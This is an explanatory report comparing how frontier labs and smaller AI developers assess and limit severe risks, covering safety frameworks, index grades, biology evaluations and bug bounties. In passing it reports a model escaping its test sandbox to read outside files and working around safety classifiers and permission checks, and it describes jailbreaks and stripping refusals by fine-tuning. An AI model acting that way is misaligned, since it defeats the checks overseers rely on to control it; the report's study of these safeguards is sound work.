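# Safety practices of second-tier and specialised AI developers compared with the frontier labs

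## Who the developers are and how the leading labs handle safety

AI developers usually check a new model for dangers before releasing it, but some are much more thorough than others. A general-purpose model can write, program and answer questions on almost any subject, so its developer cannot know in advance everything it will be good at, including how it might help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon. Three companies have built elaborate procedures for finding out, and they publish long accounts of the results. Most others publish much less. Many of these procedures began as voluntary promises. Such promises later served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI.

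### Three groups of developers

The three *frontier labs* are Anthropic, which makes the Claude models; OpenAI, which makes GPT and ChatGPT; and Google DeepMind, which makes Gemini. They lead in published safety practice and are at or near the top in capability. *Second-tier developers*, which also make general-purpose models, include Meta and xAI in the United States, Mistral in France, Cohere in Canada, and DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai in China. *Specialised developers* make a model or product for one domain or use. For example, the Arc Institute's Evo models work on DNA sequences, Midjourney generates images, ElevenLabs imitates voices, Character.AI lets users talk to invented companions, and Cognition sells a programming agent.

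Calling a developer "second-tier" can mean that its models are less capable than the frontier labs' or that it handles them less carefully. A weak model may do little harm even when handled carelessly, so the main concern is a developer that has capable models and handles them poorly.

Meta and xAI show that a developer can release capable models without matching the frontier labs on safety. Both are among the nine companies graded in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which concentrates on developers that have the most capable models, or once had them and still invest heavily in new ones. Both have also kept releasing models. In July 2026, *New Model Releases From OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Meta* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) covered Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 and xAI's Grok 4.5 alongside OpenAI's GPT-5.6 (SpaceXAI is a newer name for xAI). Yet the Index's reviewers put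 both companies well below the frontier labs on safety. Within about seven months, Meta rose from sixth place to fourth and xAI fell from fourth to seventh, changes that capability can hardly explain. DeepSeek trailed on both capability and safety. It had no model in the top ten when the institute chose its companies in April 2026, and its safety score is the second lowest.

### How a frontier lab takes a model to release

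Anthropic documents its process in unusual detail, so the model it released in September 2026 under two names, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, is a good worked example.

The process starts before any particular model exists, with a *safety framework*, a company's written policy on how it will assess and limit severe risks. Anthropic published its first in September 2023. Version 3.4 took effect on 8 July 2026, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as current on 2 December. At the centre of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is a table of *capability thresholds*, levels of dangerous ability that are supposed to trigger stronger protection once a model reaches them. Two of the four thresholds concern chemical and biological weapons:

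- CB-1: the model could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use a known type of weapon with catastrophic potential.
- CB-2: the model could stand in for one of the few world-leading specialists whom a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit to develop a new weapon.

Another threshold covers AI systems with enough access, autonomy and skill at concealment to sabotage the institutions that rely on them. The last covers systems that could automate AI research or dramatically speed it up. For each threshold, Anthropic lists the measures it plans to take and a more ambitious set that it recommends to the whole industry but will not promise to follow alone.

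Once the company has a model to test, it runs *dangerous-capability evaluations*, which measure whether the model can help someone cause severe harm. A model that has learned to refuse dangerous requests will look less able than it is, and a determined attacker might get past the refusals. Testers therefore try to draw out the model's full ability, which is called *elicitation*. They may give the model tools, or use a "helpful-only" version that hasn't been trained to refuse.

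Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 describes how specialists in virology, biosecurity and chemical defence tried to plan catastrophic attacks with an early helpful-only version of the model, usually with web search and research tools. They rated its help from 0, for nothing beyond a textbook, to 4, for insight that few experts in the world could offer. The biologists' median rating was 2, meaning specific information that saves an expert meaningful time. The model did better on some automated tests. It scored 0.81 and 0.87 on two long virology tasks, where Anthropic treats anything above 0.80 as notable, and 0.58 on a set of virology questions with images, where human experts averaged 0.22. It did poorly at designing DNA fragments to evade screening at gene-synthesis companies, meeting every criterion for one pathogen out of ten. The helpful-only version occasionally refused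 or underperformed, so the results may understate the model's abilities.

The next step is to compare the results with the thresholds, which is hard to settle with numbers. Anthropic wrote that it is hard to tell with full confidence whether a model has passed CB-1, and it treated Mythos 5.1 as though it had. It decided that the model fell short of CB-2, citing weak original ideas, poor strategic judgment and mistakes that take expertise to catch. These grounds are reasonable and Anthropic laid out its evidence for them, but it was judging its own product against a threshold that has no numerical cutoff.

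A model that reaches a threshold needs *safeguards*, measures that limit misuse. Some sit inside the model, as trained refusals. Others surround it. In a plan from October 2024 that Anthropic (2026) kept on its policy page, the company described four layers:

1. Access controls decide who gets which version of the protections.
2. Classifiers, which are separate and usually smaller AI models, read requests and answers as they pass and block dangerous ones.
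3. Slower monitoring goes over conversations in more depth afterwards.
4. A rapid-response procedure patches any newly found *jailbreak*, a way of wording or staging a request so that the protections fail.

For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic also lists security measures against theft of the model's *weights* (the numbers, set during training, that make up the model) and a bug bounty, which pays outsiders who find vulnerabilities.

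Theft matters so much because most of these layers work only while the developer runs the model on its own computers. Anyone who has the weights can run the model without the classifiers and monitoring. They can also weaken its refusals by *fine-tuning* it, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples to change how it behaves. The original developer has no practical control over the resulting *derivative model*. The frontier labs keep the weights of their leading models private, but several second-tier developers release theirs as *open-weight models*, whose weights anyone can download, run and modify.

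Frontier labs also let some outsiders test models before release. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do on their own, examined another Anthropic model, Claude Opus 5.5, before its release in September 2026. METR (2026) had access over the internet for ten business days and used five tasks to judge how far the model might speed up AI research. METR took no payment. It drafted the summary, which Anthropic could review and edit before METR signed off on the final text. METR also stated that the work was not meant to verify compliance with any threshold in Anthropic's policies. METR (2026) evaluated Claude Mythos 5.2 under an unpaid agreement with the same editing arrangement; its observations date from 23 September, and the summary came out with the model in November. Such testing gives a second opinion on one question, but an audit would need far more time and access, and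 a report the client could not edit.

The company then publishes a *system card*, which some developers call a model card, describing the model's test results and safeguards. The card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 runs to more than 200 pages and includes some unflattering findings. For example, an outside tester saw the model exploit a flaw in its sealed test environment to read files outside it. Anthropic rated the incident low in severity. Anthropic also issues a periodic risk report that covers all its models.

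Developers often use a *staged release*, giving selected users access first and the wider public later, with tests in between. Hiscott and colleagues report that OpenAI, at the US government's request, limited the first preview of GPT-5.6 to "trusted partners" to allow time to assess the model's capabilities, then opened it to the public on 9 July 2026. Anthropic has a standing arrangement based on the same idea. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have identical weights, but Fable is open to everyone and has strict blocks on risky biology and cybersecurity work, while only vetted people and organisations can use Mythos directly. Anthropic kept this arrangement for its November release, described in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

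Developers continue monitoring their models after release, covering use by their own staff as well as by customers. While monitoring internal use, Anthropic found Mythos 5.1 working around safety classifiers or faulty permission checks in fewer than 0.01% of the outputs it monitored. The company judged that the model was trying to finish the user's task and had no aim of its own. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from August, has a long appendix on how this monitoring works.

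OpenAI and Google DeepMind follow the same broad outline. The reviewers for the Future of Life Institute credited all three labs with documented evaluations tied to their frameworks, attempts to draw out model capabilities using helpful-only versions and added tools, outside testing partnerships, and bug bounties. In practice, the steps don't always follow the planned order. OpenAI told the institute that it completed external testing only after a period of broad use inside the company.

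### The AI Safety Index

The Index is the broadest comparison of these practices across companies. Its publisher, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, gathered evidence up to 3 June 2026 on nine developers and 37 indicators, from bug bounties to whistleblower policies. The indicators fall into six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety (plans for keeping control of AI that matches or exceeds human ability), governance and accountability, and information sharing. Seven outside experts reviewed the evidence and gave letter grades by domain, deciding for themselves how to weigh the indicators within each one. Not every expert graded every domain. The publisher converted the grades to numbers, from 4.0 for an A to 0 for an F, averaged them within each domain, and then averaged the six domain scores.

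The Future of Life Institute published this fourth edition in July 2026 and still listed it as its latest at the start of December. The earlier scores in the table come from the institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), published in December 2025.

| Developer | Grade, July 2026 | Score, July 2026 | Score, December 2025 | Answered the 2026 survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | 2.67 | Yes |
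| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | 2.31 | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | 2.08 | Yes |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | 1.10 | Yes |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | 1.12 | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | 0.98 | No |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | 1.17 | No |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | 1.02 | No |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | Not included | No |

The gap between Google DeepMind and Meta, 0.69 points, is slightly larger than the whole spread among the three frontier labs, which is decent support for treating those three as a group. Small differences are much less reliable. The hundredth of a point between Z.ai and Alibaba is too small to be meaningful, and OpenAI's grade fell from C+ to C on a change of 0.03 (the report's text still gives it a C+). Comparisons between editions are also rough, because the institute added two indicators to the current-harms domain, on serious incidents and on military use, and the panel gained a member. xAI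 failed that domain, so some of its drop may come from the new indicators.

A more basic problem is that the Index measures what outsiders can see. The institute worked mainly from public documents, could not verify companies' claims, and acknowledges that it often cannot tell poor transparency from poor practice. It sent each company a 35-question survey to fill the gaps. The four that did not answer, Alibaba Cloud, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral, hold the bottom four places. Answering the survey is itself an indicator, so not answering lowers a company's score directly and also leaves reviewers with less to credit. A company could do careful private testing and still fail. There is no particular reason to think that any of the four does, but their scores are better evidence of how little they disclose than of their internal practices.

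The institute that publishes the grades also campaigns on AI risk and lobbies governments about it, and its priorities shape the criteria. Existential safety counts for a sixth of the overall score, although the institute notes that leading governance frameworks do not explicitly address it. One indicator is whether a company has endorsed a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it is safe. Someone who thinks these dangers are remote would weight the domains differently, but the three frontier labs would still come out on top, because each also has a better grade than any of the other six companies in all five remaining domains.

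For assessing smaller companies, the main limitation is coverage. The institute chose its nine companies partly from a public capability ranking and partly to represent North America, Europe and Asia. It left out Cohere and most smaller makers of general-purpose models. It also included no company that works only on biology, images, voice, companionship or coding, so evidence about those developers has to come from elsewhere.

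The frontier labs are an imperfect standard for judging the rest. The reviewers graded against absolute standards and gave no company more than a C+. A second-tier developer that copied all of Google DeepMind's practices would earn a C. All three labs have weakened earlier pledges to pause development when risks grow too high. The reviewers also found almost no genuinely independent review of safety evaluations at any company, and they gave no lab more than a D+ for existential safety.

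## Safety frameworks: who promised one, who published one and what they say

On 21 May 2024, at an AI summit in Seoul, sixteen companies promised the British and South Korean governments that each would publish a safety framework. At the time, few companies outside the frontier labs had one. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compared only the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind in its first edition, from August 2024. The Seoul promise extended the practice to second-tier developers in Canada, France, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates and China, and to large American companies such as Meta and Microsoft. Four more companies signed later.

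### What the companies promised

The policy database AGORA holds a copy of the text, AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Each company undertook to:

1. set thresholds at which a model's severe risks would be intolerable unless reduced, explain how it chose them, and monitor how close its models come;
2. describe the safeguards that will keep risks below those thresholds;
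3. decide in advance what it will do if a model reaches one and, in the extreme, not develop or deploy the model at all;
4. assign people and resources to all this;
5. tell the public how it is carrying out the plan, except where disclosure would increase risk or give away too much commercially sensitive information.

The deadline was the next summit, in France in early 2025. The commitments are voluntary and carry no penalty.

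The undertakings also have a gap that matters for second-tier developers, because they apply only to "frontier AI", defined as highly capable general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones. A signatory whose models trail the best could argue that it has no frontier models and so has nothing to assess. It would still have to publish a framework, because the promise to publish does not depend on having frontier models, but that framework could contain very little.

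### Who published

| What the company published | Signed in May 2024 | Signed later |
|---|---|---|
| A safety framework | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI, xAI | Magic, Nvidia |
| A partial document | IBM, Samsung | None |
| No framework | Inflection, Mistral, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu (now Z.ai) | 01.AI, MiniMax |

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), from the French non-profit SaferAI, is the source for the six companies in the bottom row. METR's index of published documents, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, has the same six. For the middle row, METR notes that IBM summarised its existing AI governance practices without a framework for severe risks, and that Samsung published a framework for AI that runs on its devices.

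The Future of Life Institute found no published framework from two of the six, Mistral and Z.ai, in evidence up to 3 June 2026, although Z.ai has worked on one with Concordia AI, a Beijing social enterprise focused on AI safety. The evidence on the other four, 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax and the Technology Innovation Institute, dates from around the start of 2026, so any of them may have published one since. Inflection's apparent lack of a published framework is awkward because the UK government press release that announced the commitments, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), quotes its co-founder Reid Hoffman as looking forward to discussing "our safety framework" at the French summit.

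DeepSeek and Alibaba never signed, and neither had published a framework by June 2026. Both companies, along with Z.ai, did sign the AI safety commitments of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a research institute under the industry ministry. According to the Future of Life Institute, the academy asks signatories to define "realistic safety risk baselines", run regular penetration tests (simulated attacks on their own systems) and assess how people might abuse AI in frontier fields. The three companies therefore have some obligations on paper, but because they have no documents of their own, it is hard to know what any of them would do about a dangerous result.

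Some of the published frameworks left out elements that the companies had promised. METR checked the twelve published frameworks for common elements in December 2025. Nine had capability thresholds; those of Cohere, Naver and Nvidia did not. Nine had conditions for halting deployment, and eight had conditions for halting development. Only six of the twenty signatories (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft) had published a framework with all three elements, which were the core of what all twenty had promised.

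### SaferAI's scores

Stelling and colleagues went further and scored how much each of the twelve frameworks commits its company to. They used 65 weighted criteria, adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall into four dimensions, which count equally:

- *risk identification*: finding known and unknown risks, and working out how each could lead to harm;
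- *risk analysis and evaluation*: deciding how much risk is acceptable and turning that into measurable thresholds;
- *risk treatment*: safeguards, security and continued monitoring;
- *risk governance*: who decides, who can object, who audits and what the company discloses.

Scores on each criterion range from 0%, for no mention, to 100%. A firm commitment ("we will") scores higher than a discretionary one ("we may consider"). One researcher scored the first three dimensions, another scored governance, and two more checked all the scores for consistency.

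| Developer | Overall | Governance | Treatment | Identification | Analysis and evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 49% | 41% | 26% | 21% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 35% | 38% | 32% | 28% |
| G42 | 24% | 38% | 24% | 17% | 18% |
| Meta | 21% | 15% | 20% | 23% | 27% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 12% | 27% | 22% | 21% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 25% | 28% | 7% | 13% |
| Amazon | 18% | 21% | 23% | 11% | 16% |
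| xAI | 16% | 16% | 5% | 22% | 21% |
| Nvidia | 16% | 23% | 14% | 14% | 11% |
| Magic | 11% | 10% | 8% | 12% | 14% |
| Naver | 10% | 18% | 8% | 7% | 7% |
| Cohere | 8% | 7% | 12% | 7% | 5% |
| Median | 18% | 20% | 21% | 16% | 17% |
| Best practices combined | 54% | 75% | 54% | 47% | 39% |

The bottom row is an imaginary company that copies the best existing commitment on every criterion. It would score 54%, three times the median, so most of these companies could improve their frameworks a great deal by borrowing from one another. But on some criteria there is nothing to borrow. For example, all twelve companies scored zero on a promise to let outside evaluators write their reports independently and without suppression.

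G42, a technology group in Abu Dhabi, surprisingly scores higher than Google DeepMind in the table. Its lead comes entirely from governance, where it scores 38% to Google DeepMind's 12%. Google DeepMind averages higher on the other three dimensions, at about 23% to G42's roughly 20%. G42 committed to a standing risk committee, annual external audits and protected channels for staff to report problems, and scored 90% on each. Google DeepMind scored zero for a risk committee and 10% for external audit, and it often used wording that left it discretion, such as saying that mitigations "may be updated if deemed necessary".

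The study also has a conflict of interest. SaferAI helped to write G42's framework, as the study discloses in footnotes, and G42 credits both SaferAI and METR as collaborators. The scoring criteria come from an earlier proposal by Siméon Campos and colleagues, and Campos also co-wrote the study. Even if no one favoured G42, a framework written with SaferAI's help will tend to contain what SaferAI thinks a framework should contain, and so will score well on SaferAI's test. The study does publish its reasoning for each score, so sceptics can check the scores.

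More importantly, the study scored only promises. The researchers deliberately left out system cards and published research, where Google DeepMind has far more to show. Like the AI Safety Index, the study can underrate careful private work, and the researchers acknowledge that it can also overrate a company that makes good promises but follows through poorly. Their ranking puts Meta one point above Google DeepMind, while the Future of Life Institute and another project, AI Lab Watch, both put Google DeepMind well ahead. The scores help readers judge what an outsider could hold each company to, but they are weak evidence of which company is safer.

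Some of them also describe documents that have since been replaced. The study used version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, from May 2025, but METR lists five later versions, from 3.0 in February 2026 to 3.4. Meta replaced its framework in April 2026, and Google DeepMind and Microsoft also issued new versions that year.

### Inside five of the frameworks

The frameworks of Cohere, G42, Magic, Naver and Nvidia get less attention than those of the frontier labs and differ more from one another. Magic is a specialised developer of AI that writes software. Naver is a South Korean internet company, and Nvidia makes AI chips as well as models. The table draws on METR's comparison, SaferAI's study and the companies' own descriptions.

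| Developer | Risks covered | What triggers action | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cohere | Malicious use, such as malware and child sexual exploitation; harmful outputs, such as discrimination and insecure code | A new model that tests significantly worse than the previous one | The Chief Scientist, with authority from the chief executive |
| G42 | Biological threats and offensive cybersecurity | Capability thresholds | A board of four executives oversees compliance |
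| Magic | Cyberattacks, automated AI research, autonomous replication and possibly biological weapons | Benchmark scores and illustrative capability levels | An internal team runs the tests; Magic names no risk officer or risk committee |
| Naver | Loss of control; misuse, such as biochemical weapons | Scheduled evaluations, without capability thresholds | The board of directors or its risk management committee |
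| Nvidia | Cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; manipulation; large-scale unlawful discrimination | A risk category based on the model's capabilities, intended use and autonomy | Risk management teams with authority to intervene |

G42's framework is the closest to a frontier lab's. Its biological thresholds include a model that could enable someone with only introductory biology experience to develop a biological weapon, and a model that could help design new weapons with much greater potential for damage. Unusually for a general-purpose developer, G42 also wrote that it needs to develop measures for specialised biological design tools. According to G42's announcement, its Frontier AI Governance Board consists of the Chief Responsible AI Officer, the Head of Responsible AI, the Head of Technology Risk and the General Counsel. All four work for the company,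 so the promised external audits are the main outside check. G42 planned to introduce governance and basic security in the first six months, then scale up safeguards and adversarial testing over the next six.

Magic addressed more ambitious threats, including autonomous replication, in which a model could copy itself across servers, manage its own deployment and earn money to keep itself running. This is a sensible worry for a company that builds AI programmers, as are cyberattacks and automated AI research, since all three depend heavily on coding skill. But Magic largely promised a fuller policy later, describing its capability levels as illustrative and committing to develop detailed evaluations before it deployed frontier coding models.

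Naver and Nvidia each have one strong feature. Naver gives the final decision on releases to its board or the board's risk committee, which Stelling and colleagues scored at 90%, level with OpenAI. In most of the other companies, the chief executive keeps wide discretion. Nvidia promises regular safety drills and interviews with engineers to catch early warning signs, and it scored highest of all twelve companies for building risk awareness into daily work. But neither company has said what level of dangerous ability would require stronger protection, so Naver's directors and Nvidia's engineers would have to judge that themselves.

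### Cohere's case for leaving out autonomy

Cohere sells models to businesses, and of the five it is the only one that argues openly against the frontier labs' approach. Its chief executive, Aidan Gomez, hinted at this on the day of the Seoul announcement, when he spoke of prioritising the risks "most likely to create problems". In its *Secure AI Frontier Model Framework*, Cohere (2025) sets aside risks such as autonomy, self-replication and radiological and nuclear weapons. Cohere makes three points:

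- Studies of whether these abilities will arise and cause real harm are immature. They often lack a clear account of how the harm would happen, or good methods for measuring it.
- Research on biological risk, for example, tends to look only at access to information and ignore the other steps an attacker must complete. It also doesn't systematically compare language models with other sources, such as the internet.
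- Risk depends on context. Cohere's customers are businesses that control how their staff use AI, so deliberate misuse is unlikely. Cohere would rather concentrate on risks that are "known, measurable, or observable today".

The first point is partly right, but it doesn't support the conclusion. When the likelihood of a severe harm is uncertain, people usually look for early signs of it. A company can set a capability threshold without knowing the precise probability of disaster, because it only has to decide that a model which can do a certain thing needs more care. The ability to work autonomously is also easier to test than Cohere implies, as METR's evaluations of Anthropic's models show, though the path from that ability to a catastrophe remains speculative.

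Cohere's complaint about research on biological risks was fair, but some frontier labs have since built a comparison with a baseline into their thresholds. OpenAI asks how much a model helps a novice beyond the tools available in 2021, and Google DeepMind asks how much additional harm a model could cause compared with a world without generative AI. These effects are still hard to measure, but the definitions do address the criticism that no one compares models with anything. Cohere offers no equally specific criticism of research on autonomy.

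Cohere's best argument is that a model's risks depend on where it is used. A bank's internal assistant, with logging and a staff policy, would be of little use to a terrorist, and discrimination in hiring is a much more likely harm. Cohere acknowledges that the same model in a consumer chatbot would have a different risk profile. But the argument covers only deployments with such controls, and Cohere now offers its most powerful language model, Command A+, as open source, so people other than its business customers can use it. When customers run a model privately, Cohere cannot see their data and relies on them to monitor use.

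Cohere's test for release makes the omission worse. Its "bright line" is that evaluations show no significant regressions from its previous models. This is a reasonable way to catch a model that has become more biased or easier to hack, but it can't catch one that has become dangerous by becoming more capable. Suppose two successive models comply with the same small share of harmful requests, but the newer one gives far better help when it complies. The newer model would pass because its compliance rate is no worse, and every later model might pass for the same reason.

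Cohere could adopt a safety framework without running months of trials with virologists, which a company of its size can reasonably say it can't afford. METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI* is a template for developers behind the frontier. It starts with preliminary, low-cost evaluations and has separate measures for models that reach the frontier. A policy like this would fit Cohere's view that the risk is currently small and give it a way to find out if that changed.

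### xAI and Grok 4

xAI provides the clearest case of a company departing from its own framework. In the March 2025 edition of its comparison, METR listed xAI's framework as a draft. xAI committed itself to sharing evaluation results, and the draft contained specific capability thresholds. In July 2025 the company released Grok 4, then its most capable model, without a model card. Stelling and colleagues note that Grok 4's results on cybersecurity evaluations exceeded the thresholds in the draft. The final framework, dated 20 August 2025, no longer had those thresholds.

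xAI did correct the first failure. It published a model card for Grok 4 on the same day as the final framework, about six weeks after the release. That is better than never, but one purpose of publishing test results is to let outsiders raise objections while a release is still new, and by then people had been using the model for weeks.

The missing thresholds are more serious. A company that removes a limit soon after its own model has passed it should explain why, and the Seoul text asks companies to give public reasons when their approach changes. There may have been an innocent reason, since drafts change and early thresholds are often badly chosen, but without an explanation outsiders can't tell whether the company was fixing a bad threshold or avoiding a limit its model had passed.

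The final framework still includes numbers, and METR continued to count xAI among the companies with capability thresholds. xAI defines a catastrophic misuse event as one that poses a foreseeable and non-trivial risk of more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage from weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorism. It also identifies five steps in making biological or chemical weapons where its models should not give detailed help. The weakness is that xAI says it "may utilize" its thresholds and procedures, and the Future of Life Institute found no procedure that connects a breach to a decision about deployment. In June 2026 the institute still listed the August 2025 version as current.

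### Meta and Microsoft

Meta has rewritten its framework more thoroughly. The current version, Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, dates from April 2026 and adds loss of control to the existing categories of cybersecurity and of chemical and biological risks. Meta sorts each model, before safeguards, into one of three levels:

- *Moderate or lower*: the model could not substantially contribute to any of the catastrophic scenarios Meta has identified. Meta may deploy it.
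- *High*: deploying the model could substantially contribute to one. Meta may deploy it only after safeguards bring the risk down to moderate.
- *Critical*: continued development could itself substantially contribute to a scenario, or deployment could "uniquely enable" one in a way that Meta cannot mitigate. Meta may continue development only if catastrophic risks are "within acceptable levels".

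The Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk assign the level, and either can approve deployment after reviewing the remaining risk. Meta also promises a *preparedness report*, its equivalent of a system card, with each frontier release.

Meta's new framework is more detailed and covers more than the old one, but its final safeguard is weaker. In the old version, Meta wrote that it would "stop development" if a model reached the critical threshold and Meta could not mitigate the risk. Now it may proceed if it judges the risk acceptable by its own standards. It also promises to protect a critical model's weights only as far as is technically feasible and "commercially practicable". The three frontier labs have also weakened their pledges to pause.

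Microsoft also has a conventional safety framework, the *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), which covers weapons of mass destruction, offensive cyber operations and advanced autonomy. The company assesses the severity and likelihood of any newly identified risk before deciding whether to track it. In September 2026 it added a draft code of conduct for the models themselves. THE Journal (September 2026), in "Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control", reported that the draft ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. It said the draft requires models to accept being shut down and to fail at a task rather than work around the rules.

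The draft code of conduct fits the aims of Microsoft AI's *Towards Humanist Superintelligence*, which favours systems that work within limits over highly autonomous ones. It also addresses behaviour like that of Mythos 5.1, which sometimes worked around faulty permission checks. But a code of conduct can't replace a safety framework. A model could obey every instruction to stop and still give someone effective help with building a weapon, so Microsoft also needs its capability thresholds. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training, and plans for a revised version to guide development from 2027.

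## What developers test before release and what they disclose

A safety framework describes the tests a company intends to run. The best starting point for learning which tests companies did run is a set of tables that the Future of Life Institute compiled for the reviewers of its AI Safety Index. The tables record what nine companies had disclosed by 3 June 2026 about the testing of one leading model each.

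Biology is the easiest subject to compare. Five of the nine companies reported results on it, and all five used virology questions from SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks. SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test has 322 questions, mostly about why a laboratory experiment went wrong. They use images and test practical know-how as well as basic theory.

### Biology tests on nine models

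| Model | Biology and chemistry tests reported | Elicitation | Human comparison | Effect on release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 (Anthropic) | Attempts by nine biology and two chemistry experts to get dangerous help; long virology tasks; virology questions with images; evading DNA-synthesis screening; designing biological sequences | Helpful-only versions, research tools, extra reasoning time | Expert scores on some tests | Needed safeguards at least as strong as Anthropic's existing "ASL-3" package; judged below CB-2 |
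| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | Seven tests of lab troubleshooting, biochemistry, and protein and DNA design | Tools and repeated attempts; versions with fewer refusals for outside testers | Expert scores on four tests | Treated as "High" capability, which triggered safeguards |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google DeepMind) | Multiple-choice and open-ended questions; attack scenarios written by experts; early results from a laboratory trial of an older model | A mode with longer reasoning; questions over several turns | What the web alone offers | Judged below the level that triggers an alert |
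| Muse Spark (Meta) | Knowledge and lab troubleshooting; multi-step computer tasks; steps in acquiring, making and delivering weapons | Helpful-only version, biology software, repeated attempts | Expert scores on knowledge and troubleshooting | "High risk" before safeguards; released with them |
| Grok 4.1 (xAI) | Benchmarks of biology, chemistry, lab troubleshooting, gene cloning and reading papers | Version without safeguards | Human scores on benchmarks | No risk level given |
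| GLM-5 (Z.ai) | No details | None reported | None reported | None reported |
| DeepSeek V4, Qwen 3.5 Max (Alibaba), Mistral Large 3 | None reported | None reported | None reported | None reported |

The Index's risk assessment grades also cover other dangers, external testing, and bug bounties. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C+, Meta a D+ and xAI a D-. DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba and Mistral failed.

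Nobody did better partly because none of the nine companies reported a human uplift trial of its model in the table. In such a trial, some people attempt a task with the model and others with ordinary resources, such as the internet. This is the most direct way to find out whether a model helps people, but it is slow and expensive. Anthropic's system card for an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, lists two of these trials. OpenAI has reported none since GPT-5, and Google DeepMind drew on a trial of Gemini 2.5 Pro.

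Anthropic assessed Opus 4.7 partly by comparing it with Claude Mythos Preview, a stronger model it had already assessed. In *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz summarised the reasoning on biology: Anthropic was comfortable with Mythos, and the new model was weaker. In July 2026 Anthropic similarly argued that Claude Opus 5 posed no more chemical or biological risk than Mythos 5, and gave Opus 5 the same protections as Claude Opus 4.8. This approach is a sensible way to save effort if the earlier assessment was sound, but it could fail if the new model is better at something the tests don't measure.

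The companies also differ in their use of outside testers. The Future of Life Institute found that specialists tested GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Muse Spark for biological risks before release, while the outside testing it lists for Opus 4.7 covered only cybersecurity and alignment. OpenAI and Google DeepMind gave their testers at most three weeks of continuous access, and each has the final say over what its system card reports. Meta did better than OpenAI by finishing its outside tests before it deployed Muse Spark widely inside the company. Z.ai told the institute that it commissioned no outside tests of GLM-5.

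Bug bounties show a similar divide. Anthropic pays up to $35,000 for a new jailbreak that works across many dangerous biology questions, and OpenAI offered $25,000 for one that got GPT-5.5 to answer all five of its test questions. xAI's bounty programme covers only conventional security flaws and explicitly excludes the model's behaviour. The institute found no public programme at DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba or Mistral. It describes Meta's programme inconsistently, saying in the summary that it covers catastrophic risks but in the evidence table that it is limited to privacy and security.

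### What the companies' own documents add

The Index's entry for GPT-5.5 agrees with OpenAI's *GPT-5.5* system card, which reports mixed results. The model beat the median expert score of 22.1% on 350 virology questions. It scored below PhD scientists' 54% on 108 open-ended questions about repairing published lab protocols, and below experts' 80% on questions about know-how that people rarely write down. GPT-5.5 Pro, which uses more computing power, scored 81.67% on the know-how questions.

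GPT-5.5 did much worse at design. OpenAI set a threshold of beating a free DNA-design program 80% of the time, and the model managed 13.82%. In another test, it had to work out which of five similar proteins would bind to a target, without being told that only one would. It succeeded on 0.4% of problems, even with four attempts at each, against a threshold of 50%. Picking one protein at random would be right 20% of the time, so the model was probably naming several proteins or none, which makes the score weak evidence about how much biology it knows.

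OpenAI treated GPT-5.5 as High despite these failures, as it had GPT-5.4. It describes its results as a lower bound on the model's ability.

Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, dated 28 April 2026, gives results from ten biology and chemistry tests that Meta ran on both Muse Spark and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Gemini scored higher on five, Muse Spark scored higher on four, and they tied on one. On SecureBio's virology test, Muse Spark scored 49.7% and Gemini 46.9%. On ProtocolQA, which asks how to fix a faulty lab procedure, Muse Spark scored 87.3% and Gemini 89.9%.

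Meta classed Muse Spark as high risk before safeguards, while Google DeepMind put Gemini 3.1 Pro below its alert threshold. The conclusions differ largely because the companies applied different standards of proof. Meta acted because it could not rule out that Muse Spark would contribute substantially to an attack. Google DeepMind judged that Gemini's instructions for critical stages were still too incomplete to significantly help an attacker with modest resources. Both positions are defensible, but Meta's is more cautious. A company's stated risk level is therefore a poor guide to how its model compares with a rival's.

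Meta's report has gaps of its own, which the Index's entry leaves out:

- Meta did not fully assess whether Muse Spark could help experts develop new kinds of biological weapon. It put that off until a future release makes it necessary, because users could reach this model only through Meta's own products.
- It did not test what someone could do by fine-tuning the model for harm, on the grounds that users don't have the weights. A developer of open-weight models couldn't make that assumption.
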